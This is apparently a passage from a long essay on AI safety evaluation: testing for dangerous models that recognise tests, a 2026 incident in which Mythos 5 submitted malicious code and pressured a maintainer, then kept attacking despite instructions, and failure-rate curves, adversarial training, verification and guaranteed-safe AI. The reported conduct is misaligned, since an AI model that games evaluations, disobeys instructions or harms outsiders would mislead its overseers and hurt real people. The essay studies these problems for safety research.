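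People can still sensibly give a probability that training produces a misaligned AI, much as they can for an aircraft design containing a mistake. But they can't treat the AI's later misbehaviour as a series of random events with a steady rate.

The FAR.AI essay gives a reason to be careful with this argument. Developers often use a second AI system to score the model's answers during training. Training then favours any answer that gets a high score, including one that exploits a flaw in the scoring system. The process therefore acts as an adversary to the scoring system, even though nothing in it seeks to harm the developers. If such a flaw rewards deception, training could be much more likely to produce a deceptive model than a random choice among possible models would be.

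People also make worst-case assumptions because a solution that works in the worst case works in easier cases too. Cryptographers, for example, design codes as if someone were reading every message, although usually nobody is. Shlegeris points out that an alignment researcher can assume an unusually dangerous model for the same reason. That assumption is not evidence of how likely such a model is.

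### A model that recognises tests

Suppose developers think there is a 1% chance that training has produced a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and plans to cause harm otherwise. If the model isn't of this kind, assume that it is sound and passes every test. If the dangerous model recognises every test, it passes every test too. After any number of clean tests, the chance that the model is dangerous is

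0.01 × 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01.

The chance of having a dangerous model is still 1%, because both kinds of model were certain to pass. Under the rule of three, three billion trials without a failure would give an upper limit of one in a billion on the failure rate, but the chance of having a dangerous model would be ten million times higher than that.

Now suppose the dangerous model fails to recognise each test with probability *q*, independently, and misbehaves visibly whenever that happens. Its chance of passing *n* tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that a model with *n* clean tests is dangerous becomes

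0.01(1 − *q*)ⁿ ÷ [0.01(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 0.99].

If *q* is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 clean tests lower the chance from 1% to 0.37%, and 10,000 lower it to less than one in two million. To get from 1% to one in a million, roughly what Russell's looser limit allows over a century, developers would need about 9.2/*q* clean tests:

| Tests the dangerous model fails to recognise | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
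| 1 in 100 | About 920 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 9,200 |
| 1 in a million | About 9.2 million |
| None | No number is enough |

The top rows are far more encouraging than the rule of three. Misbehaving in a single test would expose the model, so a few thousand tests could provide strong evidence if the model sometimes mistook them for real use. Doubling the share of tests it mistakes for real use would help as much as doubling the number of tests.

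But nobody knows *q*. If developers think there is a one-in-ten chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test, no number of clean tests can bring the chance that their model is dangerous below about 0.1%. To reach one in a million, they would have to be 99.99% sure that a dangerous model wouldn't recognise every test.

A dangerous model might also fail to recognise a test and still do nothing, because it sees no opportunity worth taking. If it acts in only one unrecognised test in 100, developers need 100 times as many tests as they would if it acted in every one. GPT-5.2 took OpenAI's replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real conversations, which is promising. But ordinary conversations offer few chances to seize power, and a test that does offer one is unusual, so the model might recognise it.

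The formula also helps interpret real results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed cases. This is good evidence against a model that sabotages research whenever it can. The more convincing the models found the setting, the more the result also counts against a model that waits for a real opportunity.

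Testing can change which dangers remain. Suppose 100 training runs produce 10 sound models, 89 that misbehave in tests, and one bad model that detects every test and passes it. If developers discard the models that fail and release one of the rest at random, the chance of releasing a bad model falls from 90% to 9%. But the chance of releasing the one that detects tests rises from 1% to 9%, and further tests of the same kind can't reduce it.

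### Replaying an attack

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that its model Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

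Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident from just before the attack, with another program generating the internet's responses. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real.

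The edits didn't change Mythos 5's attack rate, and even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. Yet after about four edits, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. They then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models the researchers compared, six often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

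A developer who estimated the failure rate by asking such questions would have found almost no failures, even though the model nearly always attacked in the same situation. The questions measured the model's judgment, which didn't control what it did during a long task.

The mistakes in the model's reasoning weren't random either. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models used about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such tools. Random mistakes should sometimes have suggested that the maintainer was real, but every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue.

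This is evidence of systematic failure, but not of a model that hides its intentions until a test is over. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as a test while it misbehaved, and it was trying to complete the exercise it had been given. The setting also encouraged hacking, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work. They show that a capable model can persist with a harmful plan despite strong evidence against it, and greater capability alone would not obviously prevent that.

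Results from newer models are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays. Based on its reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. Its clean record could reflect better values, better recognition of tests, or both. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the findings.

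A model may still misbehave when it suspects it is in a simulation. In a separate set of simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models also mention simulations in real use. Good behaviour in the same circumstances deserves less weight, because a dangerous model that recognised the test would also behave well.

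### How much failure is incoherent?

Many AI failures look nothing like a plan. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and make a silly mistake on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of the error made by AI models is of this inconsistent kind. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

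Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from zero, when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, to one, when its errors cancel out on average.

The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, and the models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. This might be only because hard questions produce scattered answers, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

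Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the evidence for the latter was weaker. Averaging several answers reduced the variance but not the bias. An agent whose actions can't be undone can rarely use this method.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, failure rates and backup systems are more useful than the example of the model that recognises tests suggests.

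But the measure can't support such a broad conclusion. Suppose a model fails a task with probability *p*, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The bias² is then *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherent share is 1 − *p*. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts therefore has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, whether the failure was a typing mistake or planned sabotage. For rare failures like this, the measure gives almost no information about whether they are random or chosen.

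RobertM makes a similar objection in the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, and adds that the study largely assumes away models that deceive their developers. Someone replying for the researchers agreed that the writing overstated some implications for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. They said the study had measured how consistent errors were between attempts, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of coherence.

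Even the finding about long reasoning has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied errors because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

Hägele and colleagues themselves identify a case where systematic failure could come to dominate. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the training objective and the intended goal were nearly the same. If developers instead train a model on a badly chosen objective, greater capability could remove both the random errors and the errors in pursuing that objective, leaving a model that competently pursues the wrong goal.

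### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Engineers often assume that a part has the same chance of failing in each hour of use. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that AI agents fit a similar pattern. Ord used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, with each task's length measured by how long a person takes to do it. An agent has a half-life *h*, the length of task it completes half the time, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

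(1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, as we would expect if a long task were a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them ruined the whole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length. The formula predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that the agent reached that rate on 15-minute tasks.

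High reliability is much harder to reach. The same agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 51 seconds, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides that length by ten. METR found that the task length at which agents succeed half the time doubled every seven months. At that pace, going from an even chance of completing a one-hour task to one failure in a billion attempts would take about 17 years.

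That extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve, and Ord has since changed his mind about the shape. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used the formula

chance of success = e^(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ),

where *s* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the chance of failing in the next minute is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. With that value, an agent with a half-life of 59 minutes would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about three seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, yet the two differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task that agents can do with 99% reliability. If the data can't settle a failure rate of one in 100, they can't settle one in a billion.

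*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't even establish that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its success rate is 75% on ten-minute tasks and 62% on 20-minute tasks. The risk seems to fall from 25% in the first ten minutes to 17% in the next ten, although it is constant on every individual task. It seems to fall because the easier tasks make up more of the later successes.

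Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, this should have happened in about 60% of sets. Much of what looks like chance is therefore ignorance about which tasks an agent can do, and letting the agent try again won't remove failures on tasks it can't do.

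Failure rates on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao gave each model two versions of a task, one with twice as many steps. The models were less accurate on the shared steps in the longer version every time, largely because it came with more material to read. Multiplying the success rates of short tasks would therefore overestimate success on a long one.

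All these figures concern agents that fail to finish tasks people gave them. A plan to take control from people would also be a long task, and random errors could ruin it. If Ord's original formula applied, an agent with a half-life of one hour would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing a plan that would take a person 40 hours. With a half-life of 40 hours, its chance would be 50%. Developers are working to make agents more reliable, which would reduce accidents. But greater reliability would not by itself reduce a 1% chance that a model is waiting for an opportunity to take control, and it would make that model's plan more likely to work.

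## Can a worst-case guarantee replace a failure rate?

A developer that can't measure a tiny failure rate might try to show the stronger claim that its model never fails catastrophically on any input. Such a worst-case guarantee would rule out catastrophic failures whether they are random, correlated or triggered by an adversary.

In 2018, Christiano listed three ways to work towards a worst-case guarantee: adversarial training, verification and transparency. All three rely on an overseer, either a person or an AI system, that can recognise a catastrophically bad output when shown one. He aimed to prevent only malign failures, in which a competent system pursues the wrong goal. Even so, he thought the difficulty of worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that alignment might prove impossible with existing methods.

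### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, an attacker searches for inputs that make a model fail. The developers train the model on those inputs, and the attacker searches again. When the attacker can't find any more, the developers hope that none remain.

Christiano illustrated the weakness of this hope with a model whose *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 25th takes about a year and the 35th about 1,000 years. If real use amounts to a million times as much searching as the attacker did, people will find about 20 failures that the attacker missed.

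He suggested making the attacker's job easier, for example by letting it change some of the model's internal calculations as well as the input. But the developers would have to limit the attacker to changes that a real input could cause, since an attacker with complete control over those calculations could make any model misbehave.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the attacker has to find every way the model could fail, because missing even one could allow a catastrophe. Shah thought that an attacker with enough extra information might find them all, but it would be much harder for the developers to know that it had.

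### The injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried adversarial training on a small problem that Christiano proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not injure any character. One language model proposes sentences. A second model, the classifier, estimates the chance that each involves an injury and rejects it if that chance is too high. An injury that the classifier lets through counts as a catastrophe.

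The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples based on fan fiction. Then came three rounds of attack, with retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

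Ziegler and colleagues measured the failure rate on ordinary inputs by collecting 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after it. That is about one injury in 1,200, although with so few misses the 95% upper limit is about one in 390. An intermediate version missed three, and they point out that it takes a lot of random sampling to tell such reliable classifiers apart.

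The team also measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a failure:

| Attackers | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Training therefore made failures harder to find on purpose, but not measurably rarer in ordinary use. If further training could double the 26-minute search time another 14 times, one attacker working non-stop would need about ten months to find a failure, and a thousand attackers working together would need about seven hours.

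The failures that remained were somewhat milder. In a small sample, the worst passage to fool the original classifier revealed that the narrator had lost a hand, while the worst to fool the final one only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found passages with direct injuries that the contractors had missed. The 26-minute figure therefore depends partly on how the contractors searched.

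Ziegler and colleagues called the work exploratory and credited much of the system's reliability to its very strict threshold. The classifier rejected anything it scored above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of harmless passages. Raters saw no loss of quality, because a story can continue in many harmless ways. An agent that needs one particular action to finish its job would lose more by rejecting so much.

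Later results have been no more reassuring. Versions of KataGo trained further against the attack that had beaten them still had the underlying weakness. By 2026, leading models could also distinguish many tests from real use. Training such a model on an attacker's inputs could improve its behaviour only when it detects a likely attack.

### Verification

Verification replaces the search with a proof that covers every input at once. Nobody could check the inputs one by one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

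A proof can work with ranges instead. Suppose one unit of a neural network calculates 2*x* − *y*, and *x* and *y* always lie between 0 and 1. Its output must lie between −1 and 2. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the network's final output. If everything within those limits is acceptable, no input can cause a failure.

The limits tend to become too wide. If a later unit calculates *x* − *x*, the answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges puts it between −1 and 1. Over many layers, such overestimates can grow until the limits permit almost anything. More exact methods track how the quantities depend on each other, but this takes far more computing power.

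Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a program that about a million developers use to test software, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but the proof's conclusions would no longer apply to the real model.

The second obstacle is knowing what to prove, since nobody has a mathematical definition of a catastrophically bad output. Christiano suggested building a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer, then proving that the fast model never produces anything the slow one would reject. Shah considered the missing definition a deal-breaker for verification on its own. Using the slow model in place of a definition seemed possible in theory, but Shah expected it to take a great deal of computation because the proof would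 require running the slow model far more often than training would.

Christiano replied that the computation needed for a proof depends on the property. If the property is so easy to satisfy that even a network with random weights would have it, proving it might add little to the computation needed for training. Shah accepted that computation was not clearly an obstacle, which left defining the property as the harder problem.

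The claim also can't be proved if it is false. Redwood's classifier did let injuries through, so no tool could have proved that it never would. Developers must build a model that has no such failures before they can prove that it has none.

### Transparency

The third route is to look inside the model and work out what it is doing. Christiano argued that malign failures depend on abilities the model already used in training. If he is right, inspectors could study the model on its training data without having to consider every possible input.

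Understanding a model's reasoning may require an inspector smarter than the model. Developers could also make their inspection tools less useful by training away every dangerous pattern they discover. After many rounds, the only failures left may be ones they can't understand. Christiano advised developers with any doubt about their methods to treat the discovery of even one such pattern as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

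Shah expected transparency to make systems safer but not to guarantee safety, since nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand. Evaluators used transparency in this limited way in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, but its written reasoning gave researchers a reason to doubt the clean record. If the reasoning had contained nothing suspicious, they still couldn't have concluded that the model was safe.

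### Agents that assume the worst

Theorists have proved guarantees for a different kind of system, an idealised agent that can ask for help. It would need help choosing between two identical buttons if one led to good results forever and the other to bad results forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that learns only by trying things can't solve it, however intelligent it is. A mentor who knows which button is safe can, but an agent that asks about every decision saves its mentor no work, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

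*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that sometimes defers to a mentor. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds and updates the probability of each as it learns. Before acting, it selects the most probable worlds until their probabilities add up to more than β, which might be 95%. It judges each plan by its lowest expected result across those worlds and chooses the plan for which that result is highest. If even that plan might earn nothing, the agent lets the mentor decide. It also sometimes defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

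Let *E* be an event that has never happened, such as the release of a new virus. Let *w*(μ) be the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world, μ. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause *E* is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (*c* × *w*(μ)).

The constant *c* depends on *E*. It equals the initial probability of a hypothetical twin world divided by that of the true world. The twin is identical to the true world until *E* happens, after which the agent earns nothing forever. Because the two worlds look the same until *E* happens, nothing the agent observes before then can make the twin less likely relative to the true world. If β is close enough to 1, the twin will almost certainly stay among the worlds the agent considers, and any plan that causes *E* will score zero.

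This partly avoids the problem of definition that arose with verification, because nobody has to tell the agent what *E* is or that it is bad. The agent also eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

This guarantee requires extreme caution. Suppose the agent halves a world's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, and *E* takes 100 bits to describe. Then *c* is about 10⁻³⁰. Even if the agent were otherwise almost certain which world it was in, it would need a β within 10⁻³⁶ of 1 to keep the chance of *E* below one in a million. Such an agent would avoid many harmless new things for the same reason it avoided the virus.

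Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach a stronger result with a simpler agent. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a penalty of −*L* is possible. If it thinks an action has a probability *p* of bringing that penalty from then on, the most it can expect is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*L*) = 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*.

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or lower, which must happen once *p* reaches 2/(*L* + 1), or about two in a million if *L* is a million. An agent used to good rewards has much more to lose than to gain from an untried scheme.

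Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise *E*, and let *C* be a constant. If

*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*),

the agent's own choices never trigger *E* before a mentor has done so. Cohen and Hutter's theorem leaves a small probability of failure, but this one leaves none. The remaining risk lies with the mentors, who can still cause *E*, and with the calculation, which no computer can carry out exactly. Any real agent would have to approximate it.

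Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. The agent may be unable to provide a benefit that requires something no mentor could achieve. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop even after taking control of the original.

### Agents that ask in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without the list of possible worlds. The third author is the same Stuart Russell who proposed the yearly limits on extinction risk. Their agent faces *T* situations, one after another. If μₜ is the probability that its action in situation *t* avoids catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

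μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent's regret, *R*, is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in the same situations minus the agent's chance. The total loss across all decisions has to shrink here because a single catastrophe could cause irreversible harm, whereas in Christiano's low-stakes setting it was enough for the average loss per decision to shrink.

They assume throughout that advice carries over between similar situations. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's advice in situation *x*, then for any other situation *x*′,

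|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *c* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *c* is now a different constant.

Their first theorem is negative. Even with this assumption, if the mentor's behaviour could otherwise follow any pattern, and the agent asks in a smaller and smaller share of situations as *T* grows, then in the worst case

*R* → 1 as *T* → ∞.

So the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the safe action in one region doesn't help in the others. The agent can't ask the mentor about every region, so it has to guess in some. The assumption about similar situations keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but the risks add up.

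The positive theorem needs one further assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, and acts on the prediction only if the mentor has recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise it asks. Leaving out constants, its expected regret is at most

O(*T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)) × log *T*),

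where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The share of situations in which it asks also falls towards zero. It may seem odd that a longer run has a lower total risk. The reason is that the designers choose the standard of similarity to suit the length of the run, and an agent built for a longer one is stricter.

The limit on the risk falls very slowly when situations take many dimensions to describe. Ignoring the logarithm, a tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as many situations if the number of dimensions, *n*, is 1, but 10²¹ times as many if *n* is 10. With ten dimensions and a constant factor of 1, it would take 10¹⁶⁸ situations to bring the limit down to 10⁻⁸. Describing the situations an AI agent meets in real use would probably take far more than ten dimensions.

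In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to settings where the agent's actions determine what it faces next and some mistakes are permanent. They prove that the agent's average reward still approaches the mentor's. The total shortfall grows in proportion to *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), again ignoring a logarithm. When *n* is large, this growth is barely slower than *T*. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, which nobody has.

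Each theorem depends on further conditions:

| Work | The mentor | The world | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Never causes the event, and follows a policy the agent considers possible | Is on the agent's list, and always gives rewards above some positive minimum | Practical only for very simple lists of worlds |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Every mentor avoids the event | Follows rules that a program could simulate, and never gives negative rewards | Impossible to do exactly |
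| Plaut and colleagues | Is almost always safe, and follows a policy from a known class | Lets advice carry over between similar situations | Possible in principle, but expensive |

A mentor only has to choose safe actions when in control, not recognise every dangerous plan. But the agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as its mentor. A developer would still have to show that the mentor's chance of causing irreversible global harm was below the limit, and no test record could show that for a person or a machine.

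### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving limits on an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

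The proposal keeps failure rates but changes the evidence developers would provide for them. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how often harms of each size may happen in a year, and developers to show that their systems stay within those limits. They doubt that tests alone could show this. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare the situation to early bridge building, when about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

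Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, answers critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the version Ammann describes, the powerful AI system proposes an output, and the verifier checks it before it can affect the world. This largely avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection about size, because the proof can cover a particular plan instead of billions of weights.

The world model can be inexact. For example, it might give only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature. The proof holds as long as reality stays within the range the model allows.

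Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that someone would still have to show that the world model behind the guarantee matches reality. Under one proposal, machines that make DNA would have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such a proof could require simulating all 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. A commenter called this a straw man because the proposal was to check narrower questions. Narrower questions are easier to settle, but proofs that answer them cover less of the danger.

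Ammann replies by proposing a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup system if they disagree. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still recover the situation over the next few steps. This works well when engineers can define which states a machine can recover from. It is much harder to apply to an AI system that talks to people, and another commenter asked how anyone would build a reliable model of human psychology.

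Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann's essay, called the proposal "vaporware" and argued that a monitor would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. But a monitor is still useful, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether that model is right. A more serious objection is that supporters cite closed, well-understood settings to show that the method is feasible, but general-purpose AI to show that it is necessary. In the essay, Ammann gives aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles as examples of present or near-future uses, and doesn't claim that the method would solve every AI risk.

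The specification may be as hard to get right as the world model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) sets out conditions under which almost any goal leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe and stating a safe goal would take a prohibitive amount of information. Ammann asks only for a description of the states a system must not enter, which is less than a complete goal. But for irreversible global harm, that description would have to cover every route to it. The 2026 paper also finds that limiting an agent's capabilities can avert catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. Limiting capabilities may be easier than perfecting the specification.

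*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority, but says that sound models of the physical world are still hard to build. It also suggests turning parts of what an AI system has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. This would work only for some abilities. A physicist, for example, can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother.

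*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models in a form that tools can check, with a measured error. People could then avoid writing the models by hand. But as with any other test result, the error may be much larger in new situations than in the familiar ones where it was measured.

### Cheaper proofs

Ammann expected AI to make this kind of work much faster, and for mathematical proof it has. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced that its agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In November, Anthropic reported that dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People don't have to trust the agents, because a separate program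 checks every step.

Writing proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was in 2018 or 2024. But mathematicians had already stated both theorems exactly and proved them. For an AI system, someone must first write the statement to be proved. A proof checker can confirm that a plan causes no "harm" as the specification defines it, but not that the definition covers everything people would call harm. It also can't detect that a world model omits a way for a virus to spread.

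Ammann suggests using AI to look for mistakes in a specification by generating surprising consequences and counterexamples. This should help, but it has the same weakness as adversarial training. When the search stops finding mistakes, people still won't know whether any remain.

### Where the uncertainty goes

A proof, like any other safety argument, may rest on a mistake. Suppose a developer proves that, if its world model is right, a system has a 10⁻¹² chance per year of causing irreversible global harm. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, and that the yearly chance of harm would then be one in 1,000. The chance of harm in the first year is about 10⁻⁵, which is 1,000 times the looser end of Russell's range. Lowering the proven figure from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵ would make no noticeable difference. The developer still needs a probability,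 but it is now the probability that the assumptions are true rather than the system's failure rate.

Replacing a failure rate with a worst-case guarantee can be an improvement. Nobody can measure the failure rate of a system that can fail only once, but people can examine the guarantee's written assumptions, test parts of them and pay critics to attack them. Unlike a measured failure rate, a proof also covers inputs that an adversary chooses, as long as the world model includes everything the adversary can do.

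A developer that relies on a worst-case guarantee has to be as sure of the guarantee's assumptions as it would of a claim that its model had no dangerous flaw, which may mean 99.9999% sure. Engineers can draw on decades of records to support an assumption about how a valve behaves in a chemical plant, but they have no such records for the assumption that a world model includes every way a superhuman system could affect people.

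## Which engineering methods carry over to advanced AI?

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that AI developers could succeed by adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such a smart group of people had ever made. A year later he said the most important thing developers could do was write a specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages describing, for each area of use, how a system should behave and how much error is acceptable.

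Steven Byrnes argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that nobody can write a detailed specification for the AI systems that worry him most. At his old firm, engineers knew that a sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with a stated limit on noise, in a stated range of conditions. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI system that does what Jeff Bezos did after founding Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos instructions in 1994 for running a cloud computing business, because he and his employees had not yet invented that kind of business. An AI founder would likewise be valuable because it does things its owners haven't thought of.

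An error tolerance has no meaning without a specification of what counts as an error. Engineers can count a sensor's wrong readings, but nobody could count an AI founder's wrong decisions in the same way.

Byrnes still thinks developers need the engineers' methods, such as adding margins and backups for expected failures, and comparing detailed measurements with a theory, as his former colleagues did for the Parker Solar Probe. He calls these methods the "bare minimum" for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation. For advanced AI, he thinks the specification would probably have to describe the system's motives rather than its individual actions, and he admits that he doesn't know how to do this.

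One commenter points out that developers already write long specifications for products such as ChatGPT, covering requests for medical advice or help with weapons, and that these specifications grow as models become more capable. Some recent changes rely less on detailed instructions. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of principles for its Claude models with explanations of why they should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October, OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Setting an error tolerance for such judgment is much harder than setting one for a sensor reading.

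### Forbidden outcomes and unreliable parts

Perhaps developers need to specify only what a system must not do. The owners of an AI acting as a company founder don't know what it should do next, but they know that it shouldn't break the law. Another commenter gives the example of equipment that lightning could destroy. Its designers don't have to predict each strike, because they can require that the equipment never be outdoors in a thunderstorm.

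Byrnes answers that a clever system following the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If developers could make a system follow the spirit of the list, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as a 300-page list. This argument is convincing for rules that need interpretation, but less so for simple physical limits. For example, a third commenter suggests a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers could test the switch thousands of times without understanding the AI, but it would be harder to measure whether someone would decide to use it in time, or whether the system would already have copied itself elsewhere.

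Another suggestion is to build a reliable system from unreliable AI workers, much as people build reliable institutions from unreliable people. As with any backup, this works well only if the workers fail independently, but copies of one model share flaws.

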